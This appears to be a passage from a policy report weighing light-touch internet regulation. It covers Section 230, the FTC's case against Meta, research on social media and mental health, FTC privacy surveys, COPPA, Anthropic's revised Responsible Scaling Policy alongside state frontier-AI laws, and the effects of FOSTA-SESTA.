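The remaining difference is in output per person, where the United States is well ahead. Americans work more hours, and their output per hour has grown faster than Western Europeans' since the mid-1990s. This productivity gap is the part of Cruz's comparison that supports his case. But much of the early gain came from making computers and chips and from using them in shops, warehouses and banks, which did not need immunity for users' posts. Defenders of the light touch can reply that economic statistics barely include free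 services such as search and online video, and so understate what the platforms contributed.

Regulation may still have held Europe back. According to Jia and colleagues' 2025 paper, Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness blames both a shortage of venture capital and the burden of rules on young technology companies. But many of those rules are unrelated to platform liability, and Cruz's second explanation for American growth is shale drilling, which has nothing to do with the internet.

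## Did platforms become entrenched before their harms were understood?

Critics of light-touch policy are partly right that internet platforms grew too powerful to correct before anyone understood the harm they could do. Facebook led American social networking by 2009, more than ten years before economists published strong evidence that it could worsen people's mental health. But libel, harassment and sexual predators were familiar dangers of the internet long before that. Section 230 also probably did more to hold back the development of law on when platforms are liable than to entrench them.

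### Network effects and economies of scale

A service has network effects if each new user makes it more useful to the others. Ten people on a messaging service can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190, so doubling the users roughly quadruples the possible connections. Suppose most of a student's friends use Facebook and a better service opens. She gains little by moving alone, and her friends are in the same position. They may all stay on Facebook even if none of them would choose it if they were starting over.

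Large platforms also have economies of scale, meaning their cost per user falls as they grow. Software that costs $100 million a year to write and maintain costs $100 per user if a million people use it, and $1 if 100 million do.

Neither advantage depends on Section 230, but the statute did make growth cheaper by reducing the legal risk of hosting user content, and the biggest platforms host the most. Brookings compares platforms to industrial polluters that left the public to pay for the clean-up. But it attributes their dominance to network effects, acquisitions and favouring their own products, without blaming Section 230.

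Network effects can also fail to protect a leader. Friendster and Myspace both opened in 2002, two years before Facebook, and had the same immunity and an early lead. Facebook had overtaken Myspace by 2009, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in the government's antitrust case against Meta, Facebook's parent company.

### Instagram, WhatsApp and the case against Meta

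Permissive merger review helped Facebook more directly. In April 2012 Facebook agreed to buy Instagram, a photo-sharing app with just over a dozen employees, for $1 billion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, examined the deal for more than four months, made what the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called a "rare" request for more documents, and let it proceed. In February 2014 Facebook announced it would pay about $19 billion for the messaging service WhatsApp. The FTC closed its investigation of that deal less than a month after Facebook notified the agency.

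The FTC changed its mind and sued Facebook in December 2020, seeking to break it up. It argued that Facebook had struggled to move from desktop computers to phones and had bought Instagram to remove a threat. It said Facebook had bought WhatsApp for fear that WhatsApp would build its own social network. Meta replied that it had wanted to develop both services and had invested heavily in them. Whichever account is right, the government had the power to challenge both purchases in time, and Section 230 played no part in its choice not to.

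Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. He explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that the statute the FTC used allows an injunction only against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so the FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopoly at the time of the trial. He found that Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube and had only about 30 percent of the time Americans spent on these apps. Even without YouTube, its share was 54 percent, and courts seldom find a monopoly below about 65 or 70 percent.

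The judge did not decide whether Meta had been a monopoly in 2012 or 2014, so his ruling doesn't show that the purchases were harmless. The FTC appealed, arguing that he should have considered the market as it stood when the agency sued (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). It was still pressing its appeal in October 2026 (MediaPost, 2026, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*).

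People who prefer to wait before regulating can cite TikTok as proof that the market corrected itself. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly American users by the start of 2025. It got around Facebook's network effects by using an algorithm to show people videos from strangers, so new users did not need friends there. Facebook's network had also aged, and many users' friend lists were full of people they had met once or no longer knew. The company's executives privately called these lists "stale".

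But TikTok had a large Chinese parent company, ByteDance, so its success is little evidence of whether a small start-up could have done the same. The delay also deprived the government of its remedy. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell sees a similar difficulty in the case over Google's search engine, where the rise of generative AI helped persuade a judge not to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In that case the government had at least proved concentration. Judges have found Google to be an illegal monopoly in both search and online advertising, according to The Independent's *Meta prevails in historic FTC antitrust case* (2025).

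More competition would not necessarily have made platforms safer, either. Meta responded to competition from TikTok by copying it, adding short recommended videos called Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. By January 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram viewing friends' content. They spent most of their time on videos. Endless feeds of this kind are among the features that plaintiffs now call addictive.

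### Does the immunity protect small companies most?

Ron Wyden says he co-wrote Section 230 for start-ups. "The big guys can always take care of themselves," he told a symposium in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Internet under fire* (2026). This is a sponsor's recollection thirty years later, but the economics support his account. The hypothetical review site described earlier would spend $1.5 million a year, three-quarters of its budget, if judges let lawsuits proceed. Meta's advertising revenue in 2024 was $161 billion, or about $1.5 million every five minutes.

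Meta would face far more lawsuits than a review site, but it could spread the cost of lawyers and filtering software over billions of users, which a small rival cannot do. In March 2021 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a House hearing that platforms should keep their protection only if they had adequate systems for removing unlawful content. Meta already had thousands of moderators, so it could meet such a condition more easily than most of its competitors.

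So repealing Section 230 might strengthen the companies its critics most want to weaken. That is a good argument against outright repeal, but it doesn't justify giving the largest platforms the same protection as a hobbyist's message board. Congress could have made the immunity depend on a company's size, or on how it responded to complaints.

### The liability rules that courts never developed

American judges usually develop negligence law one case at a time. A judge decides whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. The two sides then exchange documents, and a jury decides whether the defendant was careless and caused the injury. Appeals courts correct mistakes, and other companies learn which precautions they need to take. Under the broad reading of Section 230, a case about users' posts usually ended before any of this happened.

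In *Doe v. MySpace*, for example, a girl had joined Myspace at 13 by claiming to be 18. The following year, according to the lawsuit, a 19-year-old man she had met through the site sexually assaulted her. She and her mother argued that the company should have taken basic precautions to keep adults from contacting children. In 2008 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the case under Section 230 and therefore did not consider whether Texas law would have allowed it. The trial judge had thought Texas law would not, so the family might have lost even without Section 230. But a higher court would have had to decide what a social network owes a child, and other courts could have agreed or disagreed.

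Carson calls this "interpretive" stagnation, and the Myspace case supports him. He may still overestimate what judges would have achieved. CSIS points out that the law on liability for faulty software is also poorly developed, because customers sign away their rights in licence agreements and most disputes are settled privately. It cites the legal scholars Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig, who found no court that had held a software engineer professionally negligent for failing to write reasonably secure code. Section 230 is not the main obstacle to those claims. Without Section 230, platforms would still have had the First Amendment as a defence, and courts are generally reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime.

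Lawsuits force companies to hand over internal research, so a legal rule that ended cases at the outset also kept the public from learning what the companies knew.

Carson's other kind of stagnation is legislative, because Congress could not agree on a change. For most of the statute's history, few people wanted one. In 2015, 74 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country, according to figures cited by CSIS. Opinion divided after the 2016 election. By 2018, 64 percent of Republicans believed that social media companies favoured liberal views, and the division deepened when Twitter and Facebook banned Donald Trump in 2021. Democrats now mostly want changes that would lead platforms to remove more harmful posts, while Republicans want platforms to remove fewer conservative posts.

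The two parties could therefore agree that the law was bad and still pass almost nothing, as the record of failed bills shows. Their disagreement would have blocked a new federal law on platforms even if Section 230 had never existed. But because the statute was in place, the deadlock in Congress preserved the platforms' immunity, when judges and state legislatures would otherwise have been free to act. This is the strongest form of Carson's argument that the first law on an industry should not shield it from liability.

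### When did people know about harm to young users?

Some harms were obvious from the start. Kenneth Zeran received death threats in 1995, before Congress passed Section 230, and Myspace was answering complaints about sexual predators by 2006. Legislators who left the immunity alone after that knew about these dangers.

Harm to mental health took longer to establish. In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported that people in 73 Pittsburgh households had become slightly lonelier and more depressed as they used the internet more. When the team returned to the same people a few years later, most of the ill effects had disappeared. In 2011 a report from the American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors about "Facebook depression", although it had little causal evidence. After either warning, a cautious regulator could have ordered research but would have had little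 basis for doing more.

Meta had stronger reasons for concern by 2019. An internal presentation that year said Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The public learned of it in September 2021, when The Wall Street Journal published documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. Meta objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on most other questions more teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The findings came from surveys of what teenagers believed about themselves, so they could not establish cause.

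In court filings unsealed in November 2025, plaintiffs allege that in 2020 Meta tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week, found that they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and then abandoned the project. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. The filings came from lawsuits over addictive design, which courts might have dismissed at the outset under Section 230 ten years earlier.

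### What the experiments found

The best evidence about young adults comes from Facebook's early years. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when it admitted the general public. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combines the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with students' answers to a national health survey. Like the Cablevision study, it uses difference-in-differences, comparing colleges that had just received Facebook with colleges that did not yet have it. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without Facebook.

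Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations on an index of symptoms and diagnoses, enough to move a median student to about the 53rd percentile for poor mental health. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to about a fifth of the effect of losing a job, or to depression in 27 of every hundred students instead of 25. Under what they call relatively strong assumptions, Facebook would explain 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades.

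They think that Facebook made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with others. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, and so had more reason to feel left out. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their classmates drank.

The study has clear limits. It relies on students' self-reports and includes no school pupils, and Facebook in 2006 had none of the recommended videos that fill it today. Its 2022 publication date also matters for the critics' argument, because the survey answers came from the years around Facebook's expansion and someone could have made a similar comparison much earlier.

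In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three colleagues, including Braghieri, paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, though they knew less about the news. The participants were adults who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would accept $102 to give it up for a month. They knew they were in an experiment, which may have influenced their answers. Their friends were also still using Facebook, and Braghieri and colleagues argue that such experiments therefore miss social media's effects on a whole community.

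In 2025, Allcott and a larger team published a much bigger experiment, carried out with Meta's cooperation before the 2020 election. Compared with one week away, six weeks away from the platform improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Both studies suggest a real but small average effect on adults, though neither measures how years of use affect children.

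### Haidt and Odgers

In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research on social media and adolescent health. It concluded that the evidence did not show an effect across the whole adolescent population, but accepted that social media could harm some individuals and benefit others.

Three months later the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt published *The Anxious Generation*, which blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in teenage depression since about 2012. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, reviewed it critically in the journal *Nature*. She wrote that researchers had searched for the large effects Haidt described and mostly found small, mixed or no associations. When depressed teenagers did use social media more, the depression often seemed to come first.

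Haidt replied that experiments like Allcott's do show causation, and that studies of individuals understate the harm because a teenager who quits alone loses touch with her friends. The college study supports him on both points, but it also partly supports Odgers because the average effect it found was small. They also disagree about how much proof a society needs before restricting something children use, and better data won't settle that.

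### Which harms did the immunity cause?

Section 230 was responsible for any harm platforms did to young people only if ordinary law would otherwise have given the victims a remedy or the companies a reason to act.

| Harm | What would probably have happened without Section 230 |
|---|---|
| A host leaves up a libel after the victim complains | The victim could have sued the host under the old distributor rule |
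| An adult uses a platform to contact and abuse a child | Some victims might have won, if judges had found that the platform owed the child a duty of care |
| Autoplay and endless feeds encourage compulsive use | Plaintiffs could have brought design claims years earlier, with uncertain results |
| A student feels worse after seeing friends' party photographs | Nothing, because the photographs are lawful |
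| A company misleads users about privacy or safety | The same as now, because Section 230 does not protect a company's own statements |
| A company buys a competitor | The same as now, because antitrust law governs mergers |

The immunity is most clearly to blame for libel that stays up. It also kept courts from deciding whether platforms should be liable for harms from predators and compulsive use, and nobody can know how they would have ruled. The immunity probably had little to do with the harm that Braghieri and colleagues measured, as with the party photographs. Students in 2005 seem to have felt worse because of ordinary posts by people they knew, and it's hard to imagine a liability rule that would have stopped Facebook from showing those posts.

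Other countries offer a rough check on whether Section 230 is responsible for these harms. Britain, Canada and Australia have no equivalent law, yet parents there make many of the same complaints about the same apps. Critics of Section 230 can answer that US companies designed those apps under US law, and might have designed them differently if they had expected to defend them before an American jury.

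## What happened when websites were left to regulate privacy themselves?

By 2000 most busy American websites had posted something about privacy, but only about a fifth covered the basic protections the government wanted. The Clinton administration's 1997 Framework had left privacy mainly to industry codes, and Congress legislated only for children. The FTC measured how well the codes worked. Online privacy is therefore the closest 1990s counterpart to voluntary AI safety frameworks, in which developers publish rules for testing their own models and for responding when those models become dangerous.

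### The FTC's surveys

In March 1998, 40 members of the FTC's staff spent two weeks visiting more than 1,400 websites. They noted what personal information each site collected and what it told visitors about its practices. The agency wanted sites to follow four principles, which governments had been developing since 1973:

- Notice: the site explains what it collects and how it uses the information.
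- Choice: people can refuse uses beyond the one they supplied the information for.
- Access: people can see what the site holds about them and correct it.
- Security: the site takes reasonable steps to protect the information.

The results were poor, and all five commissioners voted to publish them. The commissioners asked Congress for a law on children's data but gave the industry more time to deal with adults' data. In 1999 a majority gave the industry still more time, after a survey by Mary Culnan of Georgetown University found some kind of privacy statement on 66 percent of busy sites. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reports a second government survey, from February and March 2000.

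| | 1998, all commercial sites | 1998, most popular | 2000, busy sites | 2000, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites in sample | 674 | 111 | 335 | 91 |
| Collected personal information | 92% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Posted any notice | 14% | 71% | 88% | 100% |
| Posted a privacy policy | 2% | – | 62% | 97% |
| Covered all four principles, at least in part | – | – | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed a privacy seal | – | – | 8% | 45% |

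The rise from 14 to 88 percent overstates the industry's progress. The 1998 sample represented all American commercial sites, while the 2000 sample included only sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month. Popular sites were already much more likely to post notices in 1998. For a similar reason, the FTC had warned Congress in 1999 that Culnan's figures were not directly comparable with its own. The increase from 71 to 100 percent among the most popular sites is a fairer measure.

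A notice could also contain very little information. The FTC's staff gave a site credit for a single line such as "This is a secure order form". In his statement on *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), Commissioner Thomas Leary worried that a mere mention of privacy could make customers think they had more protection than they did.

The figures for all four principles depend on how strictly choice is scored. The FTC counted a site as offering choice only if it let people refuse both its own marketing and the transfer of their data to other companies. Swindle calculated in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* that, if either option counted, the share of sites covering all four principles would rise to 63 percent among the most popular sites but only 27 percent among the busy sites. He also pointed out that the survey recorded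 what sites said about access and security, not what they did. The survey could therefore have understated or overstated protection, since a site could protect data well without mentioning it, or promise protection and not provide it.

### The 3–2 vote and the reversal

In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to issue a report asking Congress to make all consumer websites follow the four principles, with an agency writing the detailed rules. The majority wanted legislation mainly because most sites still fell short of the principles after several years of official encouragement. It also said that industry had no reliable way to enforce its own standards. In the best-known scheme, a private organisation checked a site's practices and licensed it to display a seal, but few sites had joined.

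Swindle called the report "embarrassingly flawed" because it recommended a law without estimating the costs. He asked when self-regulation had ever made every company in an industry follow its standards. That is a fair objection to demanding universal compliance, though the actual rate was only 20 percent. Leary, in *Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary*, accepted that some legislation was appropriate but thought clear notice alone should be enough in most cases.

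President Bush's new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request for a law. On 4 October 2001 Muris, in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, said it was "too soon" to conclude that anyone could write a workable one. He gave several reasons:

- A 1999 law had made banks send their customers privacy notices, which he described as "barely comprehensible".
- Companies collected more data offline than online, so a law limited to websites made little sense.
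- Internet growth had slowed, and nobody had good figures on what a privacy law would cost.
- The FTC could do more with the laws it already had.

He promised to increase the agency's privacy resources by 50 percent. His point about the banks was serious, because the FTC's proposal also relied heavily on notices. But privacy groups and some of his fellow commissioners replied that without a law, companies that had already adopted fair practices would be at a disadvantage, according to Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked*. Congress did not pass the law the commissioners had recommended in 2000.

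Supporters of voluntary rules can reasonably cite the spread of privacy notices as a success. But companies posted them while the FTC was repeatedly telling Congress it might ask for legislation, so the surveys cannot show what the industry would have done without that threat.

### How a privacy policy became enforceable

Federal law did not require most websites to have a privacy policy. But section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibited deceptive business practices, and the FTC treated a false statement in a privacy policy as deception. The government could therefore take action against a company that broke the privacy promises it had chosen to make.

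GeoCities, which hosted personal home pages for over two million members, was the first test. It told new members that it would use their details only to send them the offers they had asked for, and would not disclose optional information, such as income, without permission. In August 1998, the FTC alleged that GeoCities had passed both kinds of information to marketers. GeoCities settled without admitting it had broken the law.

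The settlement order was to last 20 years. According to the FTC's *GeoCities; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (1998), GeoCities had to stop making false statements about data, post a clear notice, let existing members remove their information and get parents' consent before collecting data from children aged 12 or under. It paid no fine, but each later violation of the order could cost it $11,000. The financial risk therefore came only with a second broken promise, but it could be large. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order.

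Myspace settled with the FTC in 2012 over a similar allegation, that it had given advertisers codes they could use to identify its users. The settlement required outside assessments of the company every two years for 20 years. Above the Law's *MySpace Settles with FTC over Alleged Privacy Violations* (2012) doubted that Myspace would last 20 years.

This method works best against companies that make generous promises and break them, so it gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. A site that posts no policy has made no statement that could prove false, and the FTC acknowledged that it generally could not require sites to post one or follow the four principles.

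### Children's privacy under COPPA

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in October 1998, four months after the FTC requested it, and the FTC's rule implementing it took effect in April 2000. The law covers sites aimed at children under 13 and other sites that know they are collecting data from a child that young. These sites must post a privacy policy, get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting most information, and let the parent review or delete it.

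By April 2001 nearly 90 percent of the children's sites that collected data had privacy policies, compared with 24 percent in 1998, according to a survey of 144 sites by the FTC (2002). COPPA doesn't fully explain the increase, since sites for adults were also adopting policies quickly without such a law. It more clearly affected parental consent, which only 1 percent of children's sites had required in advance in 1998, according to *COPPA Enforcement Update* (Delaney, 2002). COPPA also allowed the FTC to fine a company for a first offence, and in 2001 the agency brought four cases, with penalties of up to $35,000.

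Joseph Turow of the University of Pennsylvania studied the 162 sites with the highest share of young visitors and found that many did not follow the spirit of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and some did not follow its letter (*Most children's Web sites don't meet privacy guidelines*, 2001). Compliance could take as much as 10 percent of a small company's revenue, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A year later, kids' privacy rules still debated*. The head of an online trade group told Chief Marketer that many firms had moved their business away from children (*Report Says Kids' Sites Fail to Cope with COPPA*). Some children may therefore have lost sites they enjoyed, which counting privacy policies would not show.

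COPPA has aged badly in at least three ways. First, it gives teenagers no protection. In 1998 the FTC proposed that sites tell the parents of older children what data they were collecting and let the parents remove it, but Congress left this out. Second, a general-audience platform has duties only if it has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13, as MrWeb's *Familiar COPPA to Protect Children* explains. Such a platform has little reason to find out, and a ten-year-old can get past an age question by entering a false date of birth. Third, the law deals with data collection, while many parents now worry more about endless feeds and contact with strangers.

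The FTC amended its rule in 2013 and 2025 to cover newer kinds of information, such as photographs, tracking cookies and fingerprints. It could do this because Congress had left the details to the agency. But the age limit and the knowledge test are in the statute, so only Congress can change them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, published its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company made conditional promises. For example, if a model could significantly help someone make biological weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. If it could not introduce them in time, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

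On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reported that it also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Muris's critics had predicted this disadvantage for careful companies, although Anthropic gave up its pledge before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

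Anthropic kept some promises that do not depend on its competitors, including its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. It now also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. It has promised to take some further steps if it is confident that other developers are doing the same. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, according to the changelog of a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

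Anthropic (2026) says that the original framework led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests, which it put into use in May 2025, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, but other developers did publish frameworks.

### Who checks, and what a broken promise costs

FTC employees could tell whether a website had posted a notice by looking at the site, but telling whether an AI model has become dangerous is much harder. Anthropic found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory studies finished. Under its current policy, the company makes these judgments itself and chooses the outside experts who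 review some of its reports.

A company also takes less legal risk by withdrawing a safety promise than by withdrawing a privacy promise. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, a seller of reading courses, for applying a looser privacy policy to data customers had already given it under a stricter one. Anthropic announced its change openly, and a company that says it will no longer pause has not deceived anyone about the future. Lying about its current safeguards, however, could amount to deception.

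One way around the problem of competition is for all the leading companies to make the same promise. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that doubts its rivals will keep their word has the same reason to back out as it had before the accord.

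The comparison also calls for caution because the FTC had to deal with thousands of websites, while only a few companies train frontier models. A government could inspect each of those companies closely, and the small number also makes an agreement easier to reach. But after GeoCities broke a promise, the FTC could make it contact its members and offer to delete their data. If a broken safety promise led to an attack with a biological weapon, no order could undo the harm, so the case for checking compliance beforehand is stronger for AI than it was for privacy.

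### State laws based on the frameworks

Several states have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California and New York.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has its own law, SB 315, and federal bills could displace all three state laws.

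SB 53 fills the gap that the FTC complained about in 2000, because a developer can no longer avoid liability by promising nothing. But the law lets the developer decide most of what its framework contains. It does not set a level of danger at which a developer must pause, and a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The FTC's proposal would have gone further by setting minimum standards for every site.

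Anthropic addresses these laws through separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. A developer can therefore put its ambitious goals in a voluntary policy and limit the document a state can enforce to promises it is sure of keeping. A cautious website owner in 2000 could similarly write a short privacy policy.

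## What happened when Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018?

In April 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking to Section 230, in a law usually called FOSTA-SESTA after the House and Senate bills it combined. Some websites closed whole sections before the president had signed it, and most of the sex advertising reappeared elsewhere within months. The law also created a new criminal offence, which prosecutors hardly used in its first three years. Trafficking victims gained a way to sue websites, but it was narrower than many supporters had expected.

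### The Backpage cases

Backpage, a classified-advertising site, dominated online advertising for commercial sex by 2015, when it took in $135 million. Some of the people advertised there were victims of sex trafficking under federal law, because they were children or had been forced or deceived into selling sex.

Three women sued Backpage in Massachusetts, saying traffickers had sold them through the site from the age of 15. They argued that Backpage had designed its service to help traffickers, for example by accepting anonymous payments and stripping identifying data from photographs. In March 2016 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these were a publisher's choices and that Section 230 barred the suit. The judges wrote that anyone who found that result intolerable should go to Congress. California then charged Backpage's owners with pimping, and a state judge dismissed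 those charges under Section 230 as well.

The law grew out of a two-year Senate investigation led by Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, according to Ripon Advance. Investigators found that Backpage deleted words such as "lolita" and "amber alert" from advertisements before publishing them. This editing weakened its claim that the advertisements were entirely other people's content. On 29 March 2018 a federal judge in Massachusetts let one victim's suit proceed because she alleged that Backpage had rewritten her advertisement to make her seem adult. Courts were starting to allow suits against Backpage under existing law, but the Senate had already voted on the bill.

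### What Congress changed

The House passed the bill by 388 to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2, as Ifrah Law's *Congress Passes the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking* (2018) records. Ron Wyden, who had co-written Section 230, was one of the two senators against. The text of U.S. Congress' *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017* (2018) made three main changes:

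- **A new federal crime.** Anyone who runs an online service intending to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution can go to prison for 10 years. The maximum is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that he is contributing to sex trafficking.
- **State prosecutions.** States can prosecute websites for conduct that would violate the new federal offence or the older federal ban on sex trafficking.
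- **Civil suits.** Section 230 no longer blocks victims from suing websites under the federal trafficking statute, if the conduct they complain of amounts to the crime of trafficking.

The condition on civil suits left it unclear how much a website had to know to be liable. The trafficking statute lets victims sue anyone who profits from a venture that he or she "should have known" was engaged in trafficking. The crime itself generally requires more knowledge, and Congress defined participating in a venture as "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" trafficking. In 2018 website operators could not be sure which standard judges would apply.

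FOSTA-SESTA also kept Section 230's protection for companies that remove material in good faith, so a website could safely delete an advertisement but might be liable for leaving it up. Unlike the 1998 copyright law, it gave websites no list of steps that would protect them from liability.

### The seizure of Backpage

| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | The House passes the bill |
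| 21 March | The Senate passes it |
| 23 March | Craigslist closes its American personals section |
| 6 April | Federal authorities seize Backpage |
| 11 April | President Trump signs the bill |

Federal prosecutors took down Backpage, the site that had inspired the law, five days before the law was enacted. Section 230 had never applied to federal criminal law, so they could charge Backpage's operators under older statutes on money laundering and using interstate commerce to promote prostitution. They had already brought similar charges against the owner of another site, myRedBook, in 2014.

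Blunt and Wolf report in *Erased* that supporters said Backpage could not have been removed without FOSTA-SESTA. But federal authorities seized the site before the bill became law, so they did not need the law to do it. The Senate's investigation may still have pushed prosecutors to act, and it gave them evidence.

### Few charges and no payments to victims

The new law required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study the law's results. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) identified at least 11 federal criminal cases between 2014 and 2020 against people who controlled sex-advertising platforms. Prosecutors charged the aggravated form of the new offence in only one of them, a June 2020 case against the owner of CityXGuide, who later pleaded guilty. They had charged the basic offence in an earlier case, but the judge acquitted the defendant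 of that charge.

By March 2021, no prosecutor had sought restitution for a victim under the new provision, and no court had ordered it. One person had sued for damages under the provision, and a judge had dismissed the case.

Officials told GAO that the law was new, did not cover conduct from before April 2018, and added little to charges that already worked. Critics of the law treated the report as vindication, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate by new GAO* (2021). Gretta Goodwin, the GAO director responsible for the report, thought that conclusion "may be premature" after three years, and in Filter's *Federal Watchdog* she pointed to the longer prison sentences the new offence allows. But supporters had promised tools for law enforcement, and the early record on that promise is poor.

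Investigators also lost a source of evidence. FBI officials said Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, but the platforms that replaced it often operated from abroad, where a formal request can take months or years. The FBI's ability to find victims and traffickers fell significantly after the seizure of Backpage. GAO cautions that nobody can separate the effects of the seizure from those of the law, because they came five days apart.

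### Did trafficking or violence change?

Opponents had warned that closing these sites would expose sex workers to more violence. Online, a sex worker can check a client's name or references before meeting him, while on the street she may have only minutes to judge him. Craigslist had opened its "erotic services" section in different cities at different times, and Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2024) used this variation in *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?* to estimate that the section reduced killings of women by 12 to 18 percent and reported rapes by 7 to 9 percent. Tjaden and Makin (2022) also found that Backpage was associated with lower female homicide rates.

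The homicide estimate is surprisingly large for one that covers all women, not just sex workers. *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?* (Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat, 2019) criticised an earlier version of the Craigslist study for equating safety with not being murdered, and for applying results from the early 2000s to an internet that had changed greatly since then.

Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022) tested the effect of the site closures more directly in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, which compared 153 cities. If the closures had mattered, crime should have changed most where people had advertised most heavily on Craigslist and Backpage. They found no effect on prostitution arrests, recorded trafficking cases, rapes or killings of women. *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (2022), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, gives their estimates as a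 2.5 percent fall in trafficking cases and a 5.7 percent rise in prostitution arrests, neither statistically significant.

The likely explanation is that advertising moved to other sites. It dropped at once but recovered almost completely within six months, and about three-quarters of the growth at the remaining sites went to foreign ones. Advertisers had also moved to Backpage in 2010, when Craigslist closed its adult section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Such a shift would also reconcile the two studies, because online advertising could make sex work safer even if losing two particular sites did not make it more dangerous. But the data end in December 2018, and crime figures for all women could hide a change that affected only sex workers.

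*Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, a conference draft by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, provides the best statistical evidence for the law's supporters. The researchers used prices from a site where clients review escorts, and found that prices for the youngest group rose by 7 to 17 percent relative to prices for older people. They infer that fewer minors were being sold. However, the site did not list anyone as under 18, so they had to guess who might be a minor, and the youngest group made up only about 400 of 4,730 observations. Higher prices could also have other causes, such as more expensive advertising.

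### What sex workers reported

About 18 months after the law took effect, Blunt and Wolf, members of the sex workers' collective Hacking//Hustling, began surveying 98 people who worked online and 38 mostly street-based workers in Massachusetts. Of the online group, 72 percent said their finances had become less stable since April 2018, and about a third reported more violence. Forty percent had found over half their clients through Backpage, where advertising was free. Some had lost online forums and lists that warned of dangerous clients. The street-based group, few of whom had relied on the internet, reported much less change.

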